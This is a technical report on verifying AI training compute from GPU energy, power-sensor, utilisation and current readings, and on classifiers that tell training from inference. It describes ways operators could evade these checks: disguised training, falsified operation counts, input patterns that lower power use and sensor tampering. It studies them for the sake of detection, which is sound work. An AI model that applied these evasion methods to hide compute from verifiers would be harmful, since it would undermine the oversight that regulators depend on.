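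The conversion factor also changes with each chip generation. The B200 multiplication took 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP and used 0.40 J with the fastest version in NVIDIA's library, which gives 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, almost five times the figure for the reference run. Part of the difference comes from the 8-bit format, and part from measuring a single multiplication, which involves no waiting for other chips.

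### How accurate are the sensors?

Most NVIDIA GPUs measure their own power with shunt resistors, which have a small, known resistance and sit in the supply line. The voltage across a resistor gives the current, and multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. Software can read either the power or a running total of energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) used the difference between two readings of the total, because the power reading is an average over one second and blurs short events. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found the energy total available on data-centre cards, including Blackwell server cards, but not on workstation or consumer cards.

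*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) is the most thorough test of the power readings, covering more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. NVIDIA's documentation stated an accuracy of 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found an error of around 5% on the cards they could connect to an external meter, which would be 35 W on a 700 W chip. On any given card, the error was almost perfectly proportional to the power drawn, so a verifier could remove it by calibration. Random errors would also largely cancel across 16,000 chips, but a bad batch of resistors could push many readings in the same direction.

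They also found that some chips' sensors measure power only part of the time. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only the last 25, so the sensor misses three-quarters of the time. In one test, readings for the same 325-millisecond program ranged from 80 to 200 W. The V100's sensor covers half the time. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap as the A100's, while its default reading is an average over one second.

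For an honest training run these gaps hardly matter. Each step of the reference run lasts six seconds, long enough for 60 readings, and there are a million steps. Hiding work in the gaps would be difficult, because Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to control when the sensor samples or to synchronise with it. A meter should still add up energy continuously rather than rely on that difficulty. According to *Minibatch persistency*, NVIDIA's energy counter does so in hardware, though any error in the resistors would presumably carry over into the total.

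### From power to utilisation

A chip's power rises with its utilisation, but is already high when utilisation is low. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured almost 3,000 short training runs on six GPUs, including the A100 and AMD's MI210. For each GPU, they fitted a straight line relating power to utilisation. The typical error in power was 3.5% to 13.7%, and fell to about 1% when they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size.

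A verifier would have to use these lines in reverse, estimating utilisation from power, which makes the percentage errors larger. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added 4.49 W, and the typical error in power was 11%. At 307 W, the average for the largest batches, that is 34 W, or 7.5 points of utilisation. Since average utilisation was only 28%, the estimate of operations would be off by about 27%. If the error in power were 1%, the estimate would be off by about 2.4%, but the verifier would need to know the format and the batch size.

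The straight line also fails when memory limits the chip's speed. With a batch of one, the A100 still drew 189 W at 0.4% utilisation, so each operation took roughly 40 times as much energy as in the largest batches. On the small L4, power was almost useless as a signal because it rose only from 63 to 70 W while utilisation rose from 0.5% to 22%.

### Clock speed, number format and data

A faster clock needs a higher voltage, and switching energy rises with the square of the voltage. A slower clock makes the work take longer, so leakage and other constant power draws use more energy in total. Energy per operation is therefore often lowest at a medium clock speed. Fröning and colleagues measured this on NVIDIA's A30 for single layers with the dimensions of GPT-3 family models, each processing 1,024 tokens.

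| Model | pJ per FLOP at 555 MHz | at 945 MHz | at 1,440 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 6.57 | 5.50 | 7.20 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.80 | 3.27 | 3.87 |
| 13 billion | 2.20 | 2.13 | 2.25 |
| 175 billion | 1.34 | 1.43 | 1.59 |

The largest model used 16% less energy at the lowest of these clock speeds than at the highest. Model size made a bigger difference, a factor of about four between the top and bottom rows. Frontier models are all large, so the verifier would mainly deal with the smaller differences near the bottom of the table.

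Number format has a bigger effect. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers at the same rated power, so each operation takes about half the energy. If the chips in the reference run switched to an 8-bit format and gained the full factor of two, the energy total would halve, and the same conversion factor would give an estimate of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A count of active cycles that ignores the format has the same problem.

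Power also depends on the values in the matrices. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that an A100 drew 67% more power when it multiplied random 64-bit numbers than when every entry was the same. The suspected cause is that random values make more bits flip from one cycle to the next. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse tried many patterns of values in several number formats and found that power varied by up to 38%. Sorted values, similar values and zeros all reduced power, although the multiplications took the same time.

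Such extreme patterns are unusual in training. Gregersen and colleagues also tried random numbers with a wider or narrower spread, which is closer to how real models' weights differ, and saw no significant effect. But they suggest developers could rearrange a model's weights to save power without changing its results. If that works, honest developers will have a reason to do it, and an energy meter calibrated on ordinary models will undercount their operations.

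### Chips at their power limit

Large multiplications often push a modern chip to its power limit, about 1,000 W on the B200, and the chip's clock slows down. From that point, more demanding work takes longer instead of drawing more power, as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) also observed for chips that serve language models. The energy total is then the power limit multiplied by time, so it gives no more information about arithmetic than the elapsed time does.

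Energy is not equivalent to active time over a whole training run. *CompPow* (2026) found that matrix multiplication could reach the power limit but exchanging data between chips did not. A chip that is waiting for the network uses less energy per second than one that is calculating, so an energy meter records less for time the operator's chips spend waiting.

When a chip is at its power limit, operations that use more energy run more slowly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that B300 chips held at their power limit slowed from 1,366 to 1,163 × 10^12 FLOP/s when the matrices changed shape, which implies about 17% more energy per operation. In a separate test on one B300, multiplying by zeros instead of random numbers took up to 39% less time. The developers did not record power in that test, so they could not confirm that the power limit was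 the cause.

Not all of the older findings have been checked on newer chips.

| Finding | Main evidence | Newer chips |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor misses three-quarters of the time | A100 | also the H100, for its "instant" reading |
| Power depends on the data | V100 and A100 | same trends on the H100; on the B300, data changed speed |
| Very high clock speeds waste energy | A30 | likely, since the B200's voltage also climbs steeply near its top speed |
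| Power rises in a straight line with utilisation | A100 and five other GPUs | doubtful for the H100 and B200 at their power limits |

### Two attempts to estimate training FLOP

In 2026, one researcher tested how well a verifier could estimate training compute from such signals without seeing the developer's code. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, an NVIDIA single-board computer with a small GPU and a 25 W power limit. The second used two V100s joined by NVLink. In both, a script trained language models of many shapes on random tokens, and a PyTorch tool calculated the true number of operations from the matrix sizes.

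The estimator subtracts the energy of everything except arithmetic and divides what is left by the energy per operation:

FLOP (in 10^12) = (E − a × M − b × L − c × t) ÷ d

E is the measured energy in joules, minus what the chips would have used while idle. M is the number of terabytes moved to or from memory, L is the number sent over NVLink, and t is the duration in seconds. The constants a and b are in joules per terabyte, c is the fixed overhead of running any job, in watts, and d is in joules per 10^12 FLOP. On the reference chip, d would be 1.75 if arithmetic accounted for all the energy. The Jetson has only one GPU, so its formula omits the NVLink term.

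The researcher fitted the constants on two-thirds of the jobs, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

| Hardware | Signals | Error on jobs not used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson, 21 jobs | power, memory | 4.5% (mean) |
| Two V100s, 88 jobs | power, memory, NVLink | 15.1% (median) |
| Two V100s, 88 jobs | power, memory | 15.1% (median) |
| Two V100s, 88 jobs | power | 12.9% (median) |
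| Two V100s, 88 jobs | all three, with a small neural network | 10.4% (median) |

On the Jetson, overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled out, leaving an average bias of −0.4%. But a verifier usually cares about one particular run, and in 59% of the splits at least one of the seven test jobs was off by more than 10%. On the V100s, the three-signal formula was off by more than 20% for many jobs.

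Some of the V100 error may come from how the researcher read the sensor. Each V100 reading covers 10 milliseconds, and the script took two readings per second, so the readings covered about 2% of the running time. This is adequate for a steady load but less so for one that rises and falls within each step.

### Why memory and link readings didn't help

The extra information made the estimates worse, probably because the signals rose and fell together. A job that did more arithmetic usually also moved more data, so the fit could not separate the energy used by each. The fitted values of a and b could then match the calibration jobs by chance and fail on the others. Dropping the two terms lost little because d already included the average energy used to move data.

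Liu and colleagues had the same problem with the B200's cache traffic. They solved it by running small test programs that each exercised one part of the chip, and used the results to guide the fit. Their model then predicted the energy of a multiplication with a mean error of 0.69%. Assuming a fixed energy per FLOP gave a mean error of 5.9% and a worst case of 25%. Data-movement readings can therefore improve an energy model, provided the verifier has separately measured how much energy data movement uses and has accurate counts. The V100 experiment had only a rough estimate of memory traffic, the share of time the memory was active multiplied by its maximum speed.

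The neural network used the same signals, plus average power and several ratios between the readings. This let it capture relationships that a sum with fixed coefficients cannot, such as a change in energy per operation when memory is unusually busy.

The researcher saw the power-only result as encouraging, because a verifier might then need only power meters. This seems premature, since the jobs all resembled one another and power alone would do much worse on jobs like Enskat and Wiesner's smallest batches, for which they recommend adding a memory signal. The experiment also didn't test memory or link readings without power, so it doesn't directly compare how the three perform on their own.

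When the researcher ran jobs designed to mislead the V100 estimators, the strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst run was under-reported by 41%. An error that large would make a run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP appear to be right at the EU's threshold. The neural network, the most accurate estimator for ordinary jobs, was also the easiest to mislead.

### How far the results carry over

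The V100 dates from 2017 and lacks the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that cause some of the largest changes in energy per operation on current chips. The experiment used only 16-bit numbers. Its models were small enough for each V100 to hold a full copy, so the links carried gradients but none of the tensor or pipeline traffic that fills them in a large run.

The researcher also excluded jobs in which the GPU was running a program less than 80% of the time, which removed 5 of 26 jobs on the Jetson and 3 of 91 on the V100s. Developers try to keep their chips busy, but large runs lose time to slow networks and crashes, and the estimator was built on data with few such interruptions.

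Calibration would be harder in a data centre. The researcher fitted and tested the formula on the same two cards, so the fitted constants absorbed any fixed error in the cards' sensors. Liu and colleagues had to fit new coefficients for each card, even when the cards were the same model. A verifier with 16,000 chips would have to fit coefficients for each chip or accept some variation between them.

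The adversarial result is probably too optimistic as well. One person with limited time designed both the estimator and the attacks, and excluded any attack that more than doubled the GPU-hours. That person had the advantage of knowing the estimator well, but a government could assign a whole team and might accept a much slower run. The 41% is therefore only the worst error found so far, and an operator might be able to cause a larger one.

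### Energy against the three tests

Energy tracks training compute better than memory or link traffic does, but less well than active cycles counted separately for each format. For large models on a familiar chip, an error of 10 to 30% seems realistic. That may fall within the European Commission's margin if the developer is honest, but it leaves little room for anything else to go wrong. Assigning an energy total to a particular model also requires other records.

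A strict upper limit on operations is much looser, because the verifier has to assume the chips did the most efficient work they could. An H100 at its 8-bit peak and rated power performs 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that rate, the energy of the reference run could have powered 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the peak bound for 8-bit numbers. The energy limit is tighter than the peak bound only if the chips draw less than their rated power. Even then, the run may have exceeded it, since a chip can perform more FLOP per joule at a lower clock speed.

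Energy does better on resistance to cheating. An operator can easily raise the reading by running pointless work, but lowering it means making the computation more efficient, and most known ways to do that save tens of per cent at best. The sensor is a weaker point. Yang and colleagues note that overclockers tamper with shunt resistors on gaming cards to get past power limits, so a foreign verifier would need a sealed sensor or a separate one outside the chip. A cloud provider whose tenants can't touch the hardware could use the existing counter.

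A single energy total protects privacy about as well as the other totals. Combined with an operation count, though, it would show how efficient the developer's software and clock settings are, which some companies may prefer to keep private.

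## Telling training from other work

A chip that answers customers' questions for two months can finish with the same operation count as one that trains a model for two months. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the finished model could process 48 trillion tokens for its users with the 3.84 × 10^25 FLOP of the reference run. A company that stays under a limit on total operations doesn't need to separate training from customer queries. But if a company has a popular model, the queries alone might put it over the limit, and it would want the verifier to subtract them.

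### What training does differently

Training uses three times as much energy per token as inference because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no disguise can remove this extra energy use. That holds for a given number of tokens, but a counter records only the total energy used. A verifier who doesn't know the number of tokens can't use that total to tell a training run from an inference service that processed three times as many.

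Arithmetic intensity doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. During inference, a language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). Decode has a low intensity and is easy to tell from training, but prefill is much like a training forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training settings on an H100 NVL, and 101 of them had an intensity within the range of training.

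Timing is more distinctive because a training run goes through the same phases at every step for weeks. Lockwood's page *training vs inference* quotes an older study in which training changed a data centre's power draw by up to 37.5% of its provisioned capacity within two seconds, compared with up to 9% for inference. Power draw from inference also rose and fell with the time of day.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the weight update was the clearest sign of training. Memory speed probably limits this phase, so the matrix units are mostly idle and the chip's power dips. The dip can be very short in a large run. In the reference run, each chip moves about 50 GB for the optimiser at every step, which takes 15 milliseconds of a six-second step. If all 16,000 chips split the optimiser's records between them, the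 move would take about 0.1 milliseconds.

The exchange of gradients is harder to mistake for other work, because separate copies of a model serving customers do not need to send each other gigabytes every few seconds.

### A classifier based on ordinary readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide are enough to detect training. Once a second, they recorded GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the server. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200.

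| Work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Other, such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining | 185 |

The classifier is a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. It calculates 166 features from each 30-second window of readings. On runs left out of its training data, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the windows that contained training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

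A false-alarm rate of 3.1% is still high for a large site. A run of 10^25 FLOP at Colossus 2 would take up only 0.6% of a month's chip-hours. If all the other work was honest inference, the classifier would wrongly flag about five times as many chip-hours as the run used. Combining many windows from the same chip would remove random errors, but not errors that one kind of honest work causes every time.

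Absolute levels of memory use, power and utilisation help to separate AI from other work, but to separate training from inference, Rahman and Tajdari dropped the levels and used patterns over time, such as how much a reading varied and whether it repeated. Because some disguises had defeated earlier versions of their method, they later added total energy, the correlation between power and memory use, and how memory filled up in the first 30 seconds. This last feature helps only if the verifier watches the job from the start.

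The classifier transferred well to NVIDIA chips it had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the training data, accuracy on that model was 100% in eight cases and at least 99.4% for the B200. Training on a single GPU model worked less well. Accuracy stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data-centre chip and tested on another, but often fell below 50% when it was trained on a consumer card and tested on a data-centre chip. Rahman and Tajdari did not test AMD's chips, TPUs or Trainium.

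### How well disguises worked

In each of the study's five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. By the end, they had 20 families of disguises. Some changed how busy the chip looked or how much memory it used, some imitated other programs, and some mixed training with inference. The classifier detected every disguise once it had been trained on examples of it.

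The more realistic test left one family out of the classifier's training data. Detection then averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% including two families designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Those two were among the hardest to detect, at 87% and 43%. The second mixed a lot of inference with training that changed only a small add-on to the model. This gets little training done per chip-hour, so it is a poor way to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP. It could matter more for a developer fine-tuning a strong open model.

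Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran on several GPUs, where the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier learned to recognise NVLink traffic, but none of the nine readings measures NVLink, so it can only have detected that traffic indirectly, perhaps through changes in power. They used at most eight GPUs at a time and had no examples of a server handling many users at once, which is how companies normally serve large models.

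All these results assume that nobody can alter the readings. A cloud provider can often rely on this, but a foreign verifier would need signed readings, a secure copy of the classifier and a protected path from the counters. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a planned follow-up project that would use separate sensors, because other software on the server could replace the readings.

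An outside sensor can also pick up activity that the GPU's readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari put a plug-in power meter on a desktop computer and found that some disguises kept its CPU very busy. The machine, excluding the GPU, then drew 180 to 230 W, compared with 68 to 80 W during ordinary work.

### Measuring the supply current

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around an H200's power cable. The coil responds to the current's magnetic field, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip or its software. They recorded 17 open models and 25 other kinds of work for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data.

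They also tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier that had examples of only the other three. The classifier detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked for the dip during the weight update raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%, which would lengthen the reference run from 69 days to between 97 and 226 days.

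*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training, disguised or not. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it ran a small language model or sat idle. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways.

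Kimpson also ran the detector continuously, with an alarm that went off when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The recordings contained 188 episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. The detector found all of them, but in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

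It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all except 28 minutes of that time. Those 28 minutes had no false alarms, but they are too short a test to rule out a rate of about six an hour, which on 16,000 chips would mean almost 100,000 false alarms an hour.

An alarm means that work was undeclared, but not necessarily that it was training. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Such alarms are acceptable if an agreement requires operators to declare all their work, but a cloud company with thousands of tenants would struggle to do so.

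The older approach can also misclassify unfamiliar work. Kimpson ran two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his recordings. One labelled all the prefill as training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed one of the disguised runs.

### When the reference recording is wrong

Kimpson's detector depends on reference recordings of declared work. It learns what that work looks like from one set and gets its alarm threshold from another. If a kind of declared work is missing from both sets, the failure is obvious. When the reference contained only decode, the detector was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

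Other mistakes give the verifier no sign that anything is wrong. When Kimpson left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Similarly, when training made up about 5% of the reference recordings that set the threshold, the detector missed every window of the disguised run that most resembled declared work.

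The verifier therefore has to control how the reference is made. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and spread them over several days, because a detector using a short reference from one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Inspectors should also run some known training to check that the detector flags it. They should disguise this training in the best way they expect to face, since a detector with a corrupt reference could still recognise undisguised training.

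### A meter for the whole building

A coil on every chip would be expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training steps in the power supply of a whole data centre. Their method follows the rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases. With the best disguise, 13% of runs escaped detection for a full day, but in a small real experiment, training an equally good model with that disguise took 93% more compute.

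The search covered rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 steps per second. The reference run takes one step every six seconds, or 0.17 per second, so the verifier would have to extend the search to slower rhythms. Inference that processes requests in regular batches could also trigger the detector, and energy storage could smooth out the rhythm. The five-site version of the reference run would still have a rhythm at each site, because the copies there average their gradients at every step.

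### Timing probes for untrusted chips

Monfared and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the server it sits in. Besides their test of whether memory is free, they propose three puzzles. The verifier periodically sends the chip a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late.

| Puzzle | What it mainly occupies | Response time |
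|---|---|---|
| Search for an input whose hash meets a target | general lanes and memory | varies widely by chance |
| Long chain of calculations, each needing the previous result | general lanes | predictable |
| Search that requires multiplying large matrices | matrix units | varies widely by chance |

The researchers ran the first two puzzles on NVIDIA's T4, an older and smaller chip, and the third on an H100. Language models running at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The matrix puzzle is the most relevant to training because it competes with training for the chip's matrix units.

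But all the competing models were running inference, so a late answer shows only that the chip was busy. Monfared and colleagues give no error rates for the puzzles. The verifier also needs many answers to average out chance variation, and sending puzzles continuously uses power and slows honest work.

The matrix puzzle would even add to an operation meter's reading. Its matrices are 32,768 wide, so each multiplication takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP. One multiplication per second on every chip would add 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18%, to the reading over the reference run, and the verifier would have to subtract this.

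Puzzles could instead keep a chip too busy to train. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers ways to stop chips meant for inference from doing much training. One option is to make proofs of work or memory take up more than 95% of a chip's computation. The essay's author knew of no prototype that reached this level.

### Which counters can do both jobs

| Measurement | Size of a run | Training or inference? |
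|---|---|---|
| Operations or active cycles, as one total | good | no |
| Operations or active cycles, over time | good | probably, from the rhythm of steps |
| Memory traffic, over time | poor | partly; prefill is hard to separate |
| Memory occupancy, over time | poor | weak alone, useful with power |
| Traffic between chips, with recipients | poor | good if copies synchronise often |
| Power, over time | fair | good in tests on small systems |

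The contrast between identifying training and limiting hidden work is clearest for power. Power draw was enough to identify training in Kimpson's recordings, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that it only weakly limits the amount of hidden work. In the worst case on an A100, a power record could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format.

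Active cycles look like the best candidate for both jobs. The matrix units stop while a chip waits for gradients or updates its weights, so a record of their activity over time should show training steps at least as clearly as power does. Rahman and Tajdari didn't include matrix-unit activity in their nine readings, but they expect that adding it and NVLink traffic would improve detection.

A verifier should still start from the chips' total computation and subtract only the work that the operator can show was inference. At a large company, even a small error in the subtraction could hide a large training run. If the company's chips performed 10^27 FLOP in a year, mostly for customers, wrongly accepting 1% of that computation as inference would hide a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

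### Reinforcement learning

Distinguishing training from inference is less useful for reinforcement learning (RL), because generating rollouts is itself inference and, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), takes up most of the running time. In the typical setup described in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a small group of servers updates the weights and a larger group generates rollouts. A perfect classifier would label the first group as training and the second as inference, even though both are part of the same training run.

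Rollouts can also run on the same hardware that serves customers. *ROSE* (2026) proposes running them on spare serving chips, and notes that RL and serving teams often use the same inference software. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) found that some rollouts had short prompts and long answers, while those in which the model used tools had long inputs and short outputs over many turns, so a meter would have no single pattern to look for.

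The way the work arrives may be more revealing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a trainer usually starts a large batch of rollouts at once, whereas customers' requests arrive unpredictably. There is also no reason for rollout chips to be less busy at night. But a company that processes documents in bulk for a customer could produce much the same pattern.

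Frequent transfers of new weights are a stronger sign of training. In the Mellum2 run, the trainer repeatedly sent updated weights to the rollout servers, whereas a model that serves customers changes far less often. A full update of the reference model would be 800 GB per copy. *ROSE* gives the capacity of links to separate serving sites as 10 to 200 Gbit/s, so sending one copy would take between 32 seconds and 11 minutes. A link counter would easily record a transfer of that size, although sending only the changes could reduce the traffic.

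If a rule counts only weight updates, a classifier can still handle RL by finding the chips that perform them. The European Commission's cumulative total also includes rollouts, so the same classifier would wrongly exclude the 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of rollouts in the extended reference run. Ansari warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers use more compute at inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also doubts that checking only total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would be enough for an agreement between rival states.

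If a rule counts rollouts as part of a training run, the verifier would do better to identify the chips that received weights from the trainer and sent answers back. It could then add those chips' operation counts to the run's total, even if their work looked exactly like serving customers.

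## Checking the counters against one another

An operator who wants a training run to look smaller may falsify the operation count, since the verifier relies on that reading most. But those operations also take time, use energy and move data. If the verifier has readings of these too, a false operation count may not match them.

### Five checks

Suppose the operator of the reference run halves each chip's reported operation count, from 2.4 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and leaves the other readings unchanged. The run then appears to have used 1.92 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that each chip moved 5 × 10^18 bytes to and from its memory, a quarter of what the memory could have transferred.

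| Check | True readings | Operation count halved |
|---|---|---|
| Operations ÷ (peak rate × active time) | 40% | 20% |
| FLOP per joule | 5.7 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^11 |
| FLOP per byte of memory traffic | 480 | 240 |
| NVLink traffic ÷ NVLink capacity | 4% | 4% |
| Differences between chips | small | small |

The operation count can't exceed the chips' peak rate multiplied by their reported active time, but a count that is too low always passes this check. The check works better against an operator who under-reports active time. If the operation count is accurate, the operator could cut the reported time from 69 days to 28 before the two readings conflicted.

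**Energy.** The energy total adds information that active time lacks. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports A100 runs that lasted about equally long but differed in energy by a factor of up to 6.6. The halved operation count doubles the apparent energy per operation, from 1.75 to 3.5 pJ. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much energy per operation an honestly reported job can use.

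**Memory traffic.** The roofline strictly rules out only more traffic than the memory can carry, but it can also reveal readings that need explaining. At 240 FLOP per byte, the work is below the chip's balance point of 299, so memory should limit its speed, yet the memory was busy only a quarter of the time. The operator could explain this by saying that the chips were waiting for the network.

The check is much stricter if the verifier knows the program. Karfakis and colleagues predict a chip's activity from a description of the model and of how the developer divided the work. In 99 runs on A100s, their predictions of HBM traffic differed from the chips' counters by 5.3% on average. At that accuracy, a verifier would easily notice a halved ratio of operations to bytes, provided the chips ran the declared program.

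**Link traffic.** The chips use so little of their link capacity that the limit hardly matters, so it is more useful to compare the traffic with the declared batch size. With the same model and number of steps, the halved count fits batches of 8 million tokens instead of 16 million. Gradient traffic would be the same in both cases, but tensor traffic grows with the number of tokens, and 230 GB per step is twice what the smaller batch needs. To explain the excess, the operator would have to claim a different layout or number format, which the verifier could test by repeating a few steps.

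**Other chips in the same job.** Training software divides the work evenly, so the readings of different machines should rise and fall together. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ByteDance uses to find faulty machines by looking for one whose readings stay far from those of the others. The system therefore needs no baseline for each particular job. About 90% of its alarms were correct.

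The same comparison would expose an operator who altered the counts on only some of the chips. An outlier isn't proof of cheating, though, because a fault could also cause one, and ByteDance's training jobs averaged two faults a day. The comparison wouldn't catch an operator who halved the count on every chip.

### A false report or a slow job?

*Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt et al., 2024) shows how inefficient a job can be even when its operator is honest. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 to 2,048 H100s, with the same amount of work per chip. At 2,048 chips, each chip performed 37% fewer FLOP/s than at 128 because it spent more time waiting for data from the others. Average power per chip fell only from 658 to 620 W, so FLOP per joule fell by a third.

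In another test, they spread a fixed batch over more chips, and utilisation fell from 40% to less than 15%. If power stayed about the same, FLOP per joule fell by more than 60%, further than in the false report. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) found a similar effect when a trained model generated text. For the same amount of computation, two GPUs used about as much energy as one, but adding more raised energy use significantly.

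A range of FLOP per joule wide enough to include all honest jobs would therefore also include the false report. The verifier can do better by calculating how much energy a job with the reported readings should have used. A chip that performs half as many operations in the same time uses less energy, but more than half as much.

How much less power a chip draws depends on what it does the rest of the time. If the trend in Fernandez and colleagues' figures holds, an H100 at half the speed would draw about 8% less power. Chips evidently still draw a lot of power while waiting for the network.

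Other figures suggest a larger difference. Karfakis and colleagues use a published value of 0.70 pJ per 16-bit matrix operation on the A100. At that rate, arithmetic would account for about 40% of the reference chip's energy, and halving the arithmetic would save about 20%. Enskat and Wiesner's line for the A100 gives about the same saving, with power falling from 307 W to 244 W when utilisation halves from 28% to 14%.

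The false report therefore leaves 8 to 20% of the measured energy unexplained. The verifier will notice this gap only if its power model's error is smaller than the gap.

### How accurate are power models?

AccelWattch, an older and widely used power model, can estimate a GPU's power draw from its performance counters, according to the survey *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020). Its accuracy depends heavily on where it is used. In *Wattchmen*, Tran, Maiterth and colleagues (2026) tested it on V100s, the chip its developers had validated it on, but in a different cluster, and found an average error of 32%, twice what the developers had reported. The cluster's cards had a power limit of 300 W instead of 250 W and a higher maximum clock speed.

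Tran and colleagues built their own model from 90 small test programs, each with a different mix of instructions. They measured the energy each program used and solved the resulting equations for the energy of each instruction. To predict the energy of a new program, they multiply each instruction's energy by the number of times the program executes it, then add the energy the chip uses regardless of its work. Over 16 programs, the average error was 14% on the V100, 11% on the A100 and 12% on the H100.

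The H100 result shows how a new chip can cause errors. The test programs did not include the H100's large matrix instructions, so the model assigned them the average energy of similar instructions. Direct measurements covered only 66% of the instructions in the H100 programs, and such estimates raised coverage to 92%.

Models designed for AI can do better. *EnergAIzer* (2026) gives an expected error of 3 to 5% for single operations and 8 to 12% for whole programs, on A100 and A10 chips running at a fixed clock speed. Karfakis and colleagues use this formula:

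energy = sum of (events × energy per event) + static power × time

The events include matrix operations, other arithmetic, and bytes moved to and from each level of memory and between chips. Karfakis and colleagues took the energy per event from published measurements and did not adjust it to fit their test runs. The average error was 3.0% over 27 training runs on two to eight A100s, and 4.4% for training on a single A100.

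| Power model | Tested on | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| AccelWattch | V100s in another cluster | 32% |
| Tran and colleagues | H100 | 12% |
| *EnergAIzer* | A100 and A10, whole programs | 8–12% |
| Karfakis and colleagues | 2 to 8 A100s, training | 3.0% |

A verifier has to set the band wider than the average error, or many honestly reported jobs would fall outside it. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two and a half times the average. That gives a band of ±7.5% for the most accurate model in the table, ±30% for Tran and colleagues' model on the H100, and ±80% for AccelWattch. With a band of ±30%, the halved count would not stand out. With ±7.5%, a 20% gap would be obvious, but an 8% gap would be only just outside the band.

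Karfakis and colleagues' 3.0% figure is probably optimistic for a large run. They knew exactly which program was running, used at most eight chips at once, and did not test their energy predictions on the H100. Their predictions of chip activity, such as operations and bytes, were off by 6.6% on the H100, against 3.3% on the A100.

### One chip and 16,000 chips

Random errors partly cancel when the verifier adds up readings from many chips. Over 16,000 chips, the average error falls by a factor of about 126, the square root of 16,000. But this works only for errors that differ from chip to chip, and if the power model is wrong about a particular program, the error is the same on every chip that runs it.

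When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same type, energy per operation agreed to within 2 to 3%. All the chips in a run therefore probably share most of the errors in the table above.

The next table shows what share of the operations an operator would have to leave out before the energy fell outside the band. It assumes 3% random variation between chips. The lower figure in each range applies if halving the operations saves 20% of the energy, and the higher one if it saves 8%.

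| Average error of the power model | One chip | 16,000 chips, model error shared | 16,000 chips, all errors random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24–62% | 19–48% | 0.2–0.5% |
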